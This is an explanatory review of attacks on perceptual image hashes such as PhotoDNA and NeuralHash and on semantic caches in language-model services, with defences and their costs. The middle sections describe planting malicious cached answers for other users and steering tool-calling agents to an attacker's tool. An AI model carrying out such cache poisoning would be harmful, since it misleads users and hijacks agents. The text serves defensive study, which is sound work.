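A service can catch more altered copies by allowing a greater distance between matching hashes, but it then flags more unrelated pictures. This distance limit is separate from Apple's threshold of 30 matches per account. Jain and colleagues measured the effect for PDQ by comparing 500,000 pictures with a database of 100,000 others. They scaled the results to the 4.5 billion images shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017.

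| Bits that may differ, out of 256 | Share of pictures flagged | Wrong flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 5 million |
| 70 | 0.2% | 7 million |
| 85 | 3% | 135 million |
| 90 | 36% | 1.6 billion |

The attack on PDQ succeeded for every picture at all four settings. A higher threshold only forced the attacker to make larger changes. Even at a threshold of 90 bits, an average change of about 25 brightness steps was enough for 73% of pictures. Jain and colleagues call such changes imperceptible, although they are about three times the usual limit in hashing experiments.

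The first two rows probably overstate the number of false alarms. Four hashes each produced about 5 million flags at their lowest thresholds, which suggests that many of the flags marked real near-duplicates in ImageNet. The jump between 70 and 90 bits is more informative because unrelated pictures start to match there.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured both sides of the trade-off for PhotoDNA on the celebrity photos. They considered at least 4,629 of these photos near-duplicates of others in the set.

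| PhotoDNA distance allowed | Near-duplicates missed | False pairs found | Estimated share of photos with a false match, 1 million photos | Same, 100 million photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24% | 1 | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 175 | 18% | 32 | 0.16% | 16% |

The higher threshold found 294 more near-duplicates and 31 more false pairs. In a collection of 100 million photos, about one photo in six would have a false match at this threshold. The estimates for a distance of 150 are very uncertain because they are based on only one pair.

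The miss rates are much higher than in earlier work. Steinebach evaluated PhotoDNA without attackers and, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, found that thresholds between 150 and 175 catch more than 99% of copies without false matches. The choice of test pictures may explain part of the gap. The near-duplicates in the newer study include separate photos of a person in almost the same pose, which a tool for finding copies is less expected to match.

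Reported false-positive rates also depend on the unit. A 2023 European Commission report gives PhotoDNA's rate as no more than one in 50 billion, a figure that comes from testimony by one of the system's developers. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report rates many orders of magnitude higher, but they count the share of photos with a false match. Per comparison, their single pair at a distance of 150 gives a rate of about one in 20 billion, fairly close to the official figure. At 175, the rate is one in 640 million. The testimony does not explain how the developer arrived at the number, so outsiders cannot tell which unit it uses. If a service compares each upload with a million references, a rate of one in 20 billion per comparison means one false match in every 20,000 uploads.

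Requiring several matches before flagging an account reduces accidental flags but does little against people who alter their pictures. Jain and colleagues modelled two users who each send 1,000 pictures. One user's pictures include 100 illegal ones that have been altered. The system was about equally likely to flag either user, because the altered pictures matched no more often than ordinary ones.

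### Laboratory attacks and attacks in use

Apple never deployed NeuralHash for its announced purpose, so there is no record of attacks on the complete system. The experiments tested the network and the matrix but not Apple's second hash or human review, either of which might have caught crafted false matches.

More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA daily. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that their results hold for the version Microsoft currently deploys, and that they are discussing the problems with the company, but they ran their tests on leaked code and public photos. None of these studies measured how often people alter illegal pictures to avoid detection, or whether anyone has framed another user with a crafted picture.

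Tests on live services are rare. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, attacked real image search engines without inside knowledge and had moderate success on Google and Yandex. Such attacks can therefore work against an unknown system, but image search engines have no human reviewers, and their operators have little reason to watch for evasion.

Operators publish little about their errors. Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% for 2024, after appeals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider this in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA. However, Meta's rate is probably the share of flagged items that were wrongly flagged, while their estimates are for the share of all photos. Meta's rate also leaves out pictures the system missed, because users don't appeal those.

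Prokos and colleagues point out that services scanning images on their own servers limit the damage from false matches by keeping the hash database secret and having people check each match. The provider can already see the pictures, so a false match reveals nothing new to it. In an encrypted messaging service, a match might be the only reason anyone outside the conversation sees a picture. A false match then exposes a private photo, even if the reviewer dismisses it at once.

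An attacker could also target the database. Prokos and colleagues describe someone who alters an illegal picture to match a legal one, such as a political image, and gets it added to the database. The system would then flag everyone who shares the legal image. Apple planned to accept only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted independently. This would make it harder for a single government to add an entry, but a crafted picture that circulates widely could still reach both organisations, leaving human review as the remaining safeguard.

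## Tests on services that reuse or flag requests by similarity

A person often checks a picture filter's matches before anyone acts on them, but language-model services that reuse answers for similar requests usually have no such check. If two requests match, the second user gets the first user's answer.

In semantic caching, a service embeds each incoming request and looks for the closest stored one. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the service returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the language model writes a new answer, and the service stores it with the request and the request's embedding. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes caches of this kind from AWS, Azure and Alibaba, as well as GPTCache, the largest open-source one. The threshold is usually a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.8. By default, GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries, and Alibaba's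 cache deletes each entry after ten seconds.

Other designs store the model's intermediate computations instead of finished answers and can use LSH to match requests. They build the key with Charikar's sign hash, using a fixed random matrix, and two requests match only if their whole keys agree, as with NeuralHash. Two requests with a cosine similarity of 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees, would always match at a threshold of 0.8 but would share a 16-bit key only about 2.5% of the time.

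### Wrong answers without an attacker

Microsoft warns in its documentation that semantic caching can return incorrect, outdated or unsafe responses because it matches requests by similarity. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by replaying real prompts through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid only if the benchmark put both prompts in the same group. By that standard, 84% of hits were invalid for prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, 86% for search queries and 47% for classification tasks.

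How strict a similarity threshold of 0.90 is depends on the embedding model. In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds that accepted all of 500 pairs of paraphrased questions as matches. The threshold was 0.888 for a small version of the E5 model and 0.617 for MiniLM. On the small E5 model, 0.90 is only slightly stricter than the threshold that accepted every pair.

### Planting an answer for another user

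An attacker can cause wrong hits on purpose. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who shares a cache with other users. The attacker sends a request that contains a malicious instruction but has an embedding close to that of an ordinary question. The model answers the request, and the service stores the answer. When someone else asks the ordinary question, the cache returns the planted answer directly, whereas in corpus poisoning the language model still reads the retrieved text before it answers.

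This attacker can send requests and see the answers, but doesn't know the embedding model's weights or the threshold. The attacker uses a public embedding model to choose the wording, then checks the result on the real service. Faster responses help reveal which requests hit the cache.

| Cache | Planted entry matched the ordinary question | Simpler search method |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine threshold of 0.8 | 86.9% | 36.2% |
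| LSH key | 85.8% | 34.0% |
| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 12.4% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 15.2% |

The attack scored 2 to 5 points lower when it filtered candidates on the public model first, which reduced the number of requests to the target. The planted answer also had to do what the attacker wanted, and it did for 81.1% of questions with the cosine cache and 83.0% with the LSH cache.

These results come from only 50 ordinary questions. If each question counts as one independent trial, a measured rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate between about 75% and 94%. The difference between AWS and Azure could therefore be due to chance.

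The choice of embedding models also favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues prepared the requests on BGE and tested the cache on E5. Of all 12 pairings of four models they tried, this one had the highest hit rate, 86.9%, compared with an average of about 64% and a low of 49.8%. When the attacker used the same model as the cache, the rate was 92% to 94%. The threshold of 0.8 was also looser than E5 needed, according to the paraphrase test by Liang and colleagues. However, the high rates on AWS and Azure show that the attack doesn't depend on this combination.

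In a test on agents that call software tools, planted entries in the cosine cache matched 90.6% of tasks. The rate at which the agent chose the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, about what one would expect if every match led to the wrong tool. The paper's formula defines this rate as the share of tasks that used the attacker's tool, but that would contradict the match rate.

#### What the attacker knows about the LSH matrix

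The formula that guides the attack on the LSH cache includes the random matrix, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this matrix is the target's or one the attacker made up. If it is the target's, the attacker has white-box access to the hash functions, and the 85.8% result is not evidence about a cache with a secret matrix.

A secret matrix might not help much anyway, because the attacker can try again. Suppose each planted request is 20 degrees from the ordinary question and the key has 16 bits. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of success, and at least one of twelve independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time. Similar requests tend to fail together, so a real attacker would probably need more attempts. The proofs that hidden randomness protects an index don't apply here, because they concern missed neighbours rather than false matches.

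#### A second study with ordinary wording

Wu and colleagues tested a different kind of planted request, which repeated the target question and added text that led the model to a wrong answer. They ran 500 attempts for each case. Depending on the wording, the attack succeeded 76% to 87% of the time on AWS, 77% to 93% on Alibaba's service and 85% to 91% on Azure. The attackers did not know the embedding models, and each planted request competed with 1,000 other cached questions.

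The attack also worked when other users paraphrased the target question. In a test on GPTCache with 20 target questions and 20 paraphrases of each, 95.7% of the paraphrases returned the planted answer. The figure fell to 70.0% when the attacker used the model's weights, because this tuned the planted request to one exact wording. The attack was less successful when the cache held genuine questions that closely resembled the target, and much less successful at similarity thresholds above 0.95.

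### Do locality and collision resistance conflict?

Zhang and colleagues argue that semantic caches are vulnerable by design. In a cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same output. A cache key has to do the opposite and stay the same when the wording changes slightly. They conclude that a cache cannot have both a high hit rate and strong resistance to collisions, and they support this with a lemma:

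P(wrong answer, given a hit) ≥ 1 − P(stored answer is right)/h,

where h is the hit rate for a stored answer and P(stored answer is right) is the share of all requests that the answer would suit. For example, if 30 of 100 requests hit an entry and its answer suits only 20 of the 100, at least ten hits are wrong, or one in three.

The lemma is correct, but it doesn't prove the conflict. It only counts requests, so it applies to any matching rule, even a person deciding which answers to reuse. If the stored answer suits 40 of the 100 requests, the bound is negative, and all 30 hits could be right. The lemma also doesn't show that an attacker can find a wrong hit. A cache might have many wrong hits that nobody can predict, or very few that are easy to find.

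Robust property-preserving hashes can detect when two bit strings are close and are also hard to fool, so locality and resistance to attack can coexist. Each lookup needs one comparison per stored entry, which could be feasible for a cache with 1,000 entries. But such a hash would protect only the comparison of embeddings. It wouldn't stop the attacks on semantic caches, which work by giving two different requests similar embeddings.

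*Similarity Is Not Validity* argues that adding a condition to a question can change the right answer while barely moving the embedding. If a request that needs a different answer is closer to the stored request than a true paraphrase is, no similarity threshold can accept the paraphrase without also accepting that request. The paper adds that no method using only the embeddings can recover information they have lost.

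In an experiment, a classifier that used only the two embeddings blocked 61.5% of planted answers when allowed to reject 5% of valid hits. One that used measurements on parts of the text blocked 96.7%. This shows that the text helps in practice, but not that the embeddings had lost the information. Two different texts rarely have exactly the same embedding, so the embeddings may still contain the difference in a form that is hard to use.

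### Defences and their costs

#### Separate caches

Giving each user a separate cache completely stops attacks on other users. But Wu and colleagues note that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly, so most of the savings come from sharing. None of these studies measured how many hits separate caches would lose. Microsoft's set-up example for Azure splits the cache by subscription, but if an app serves all its users through one subscription, they still share a cache.

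#### Secret salts and text filters

A service can also add a secret random string, called a salt, to every request before embedding it. Paraphrases should still match because they all get the same salt, but a request that an attacker prepared without the salt gets a slightly different embedding from the one the attacker expected. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a salt lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21.0 points on the cosine cache and 10.8 on the LSH cache.

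Filters that reject unnatural text can block many ordinary requests. Wu and colleagues tested one that caught nearly all planted requests, but only 22% of the requests it flagged were malicious.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* compares several defences on E5 with a starting threshold of 0.90. Each defence was allowed to reject about 5% of valid hits. The table shows the share of planted entries that each defence blocked in three attacks: the key-collision attack, questions with a wrong answer added through a template, and fluent rewrites that blend the two.

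| Defence | Key collisions | Templates | Fluent rewrites | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | none |
| Text filter | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 79 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4.4 s |
| LaCache | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 109 ms |
| Deletion check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

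The salt did much better here than in the first study, mainly because this test also adjusted the threshold. Raising the threshold alone blocked 95.5% of key collisions, so that attack's success depends heavily on a low threshold. However, the attacker didn't know about the higher threshold and might have come closer by searching longer.

#### Checking the start of the answer

LaCache checks the answer as well as the question. When a request hits the cache, a model generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer. The service embeds these tokens and the first 20 tokens of the stored answer, and reuses the stored answer only if the two embeddings are similar enough. An attacker can choose the planted question freely but has less control over how the answer begins.

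In the main tests by Liang and colleagues, which covered key collisions and one kind of template, LaCache cut the attack's hit rate from between 79% and 95% to between 0% and 4%. These figures count only requests that had already led the model to write the attacker's answer. Paraphrased questions still hit the cache 93% of the time in the default set-up, down from 100%, and 85% to 93% of the time across all four set-ups. The rate in the default set-up fell to about 88% when the model's answers varied more or the questions came with different small talk. Each check took 69 milliseconds with a faster way of generating the tokens. The researchers estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of an ordinary cache's savings.

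They also prove that LaCache detects attacks with high probability, assuming that the planted answer differs enough from the genuine one and that the difference appears in the opening tokens. The proof therefore only has to show that the hash detects a difference that the assumptions already guarantee.

Planted answers can break either assumption. When an attacker asked for the correct answer first and the malicious text afterwards, about 17% of all attempts succeeded. In 29 of the 34 successful cases, the user got the complete correct answer first, and the added text often contradicted it. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the attack implausible to readers. Their argument is less reassuring for an agent that might act on an instruction at the end of an answer.

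Short false answers can also pass. In one of the paper's examples, the stored answer names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its similarity to the genuine answer is 0.82, and the default set-up accepts anything at or above 0.70. A false boiling point for water scores 0.83. LaCache would therefore serve both, although the paper mentions only that they score lower than correct paraphrases. These high scores probably explain the weak results on templates and fluent rewrites in the table above, where the planted answers were plausible wrong facts. Many of the planted answers in LaCache's own tests were refusals, advertisements or malicious links, which look very different from a genuine answer.

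#### Deleting parts of the stored question

The deletion check looks for text that someone has added to a question. Suppose a user asks when a man died, and the stored request asks the same thing but ends with a false year. Removing the year makes the stored request more similar to the user's question, which is suspicious. The service checks whether the removed text influenced the stored answer, for example by looking for the year there. If it did, the service rejects the hit. Removing "please tell me" also increases the similarity, but that phrase doesn't affect the answer, so the service can still reuse the stored answer.

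The service embeds the shortened versions when it stores the request, so a hit needs no extra model calls, but each entry takes up 11 to 104 kB more. On the LMArena prompts, the check rejected 31% of all hits but only 5.3% of the valid ones, so it also removed many wrong answers that no attacker had planted.

The comparison may favour this defence, because the same team designed both the deletion check and the fluent attack. The team also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. The strongest knew the user's exact question in advance, and the defence cut its success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%. The check must cover everything the attacker wrote, because if a service embeds only the last message of a conversation, an attacker can put the misleading text in an earlier one.

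### Detecting repeated similar queries

An attacker who tries many versions of a request on a live service produces a series of similar queries. Some image classifiers check for such a series, because an attacker without the network's weights may need tens of thousands of similar queries to find an adversarial example. The Blacklight detector rounds the pixel values, hashes small pieces of each picture and flags a query that shares too many hashes with earlier ones.

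As with an LSH index, the hashes only approximate the distance that matters. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, define an (epsilon, delta)-adversarial example on a distance function as a pair of inputs x and x′ with

D(x, x′) ≤ epsilon, but D̃(x, x′) ≥ delta,

where D is the intended distance and D̃ is the approximation. The two queries are close, but the detector treats them as far apart. A false negative in an LSH index is the same kind of error. The researchers evaded Blacklight by making small changes throughout each picture, so that its pieces no longer matched those of earlier queries.

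Their own detector rounds pixel values more coarsely and adds secret and random shifts. It then checks whether the classifier's confidence changes in a pattern over a series of similar queries, as it tends to when someone is searching for an adversarial example. Frames from a security camera can be just as similar without producing such a pattern. On ImageNet, the detector had an average detection rate of 100% over five attacks and a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 91% and 42% for Blacklight with its default settings. Tuning Blacklight removed its false positives but reduced its detection rate to 54%.

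Lee and colleagues also tested attacks that first learn how much noise they need to avoid detection. Two of these succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet pictures against Blacklight, and on none against the new similarity test. With only 20 pictures per attack, the true success rate against the new test could be as high as 14%. Coarse rounding without the random shifts also stopped every attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the randomness helped. The researchers did not report testing the new similarity test against the method they had used to evade Blacklight.
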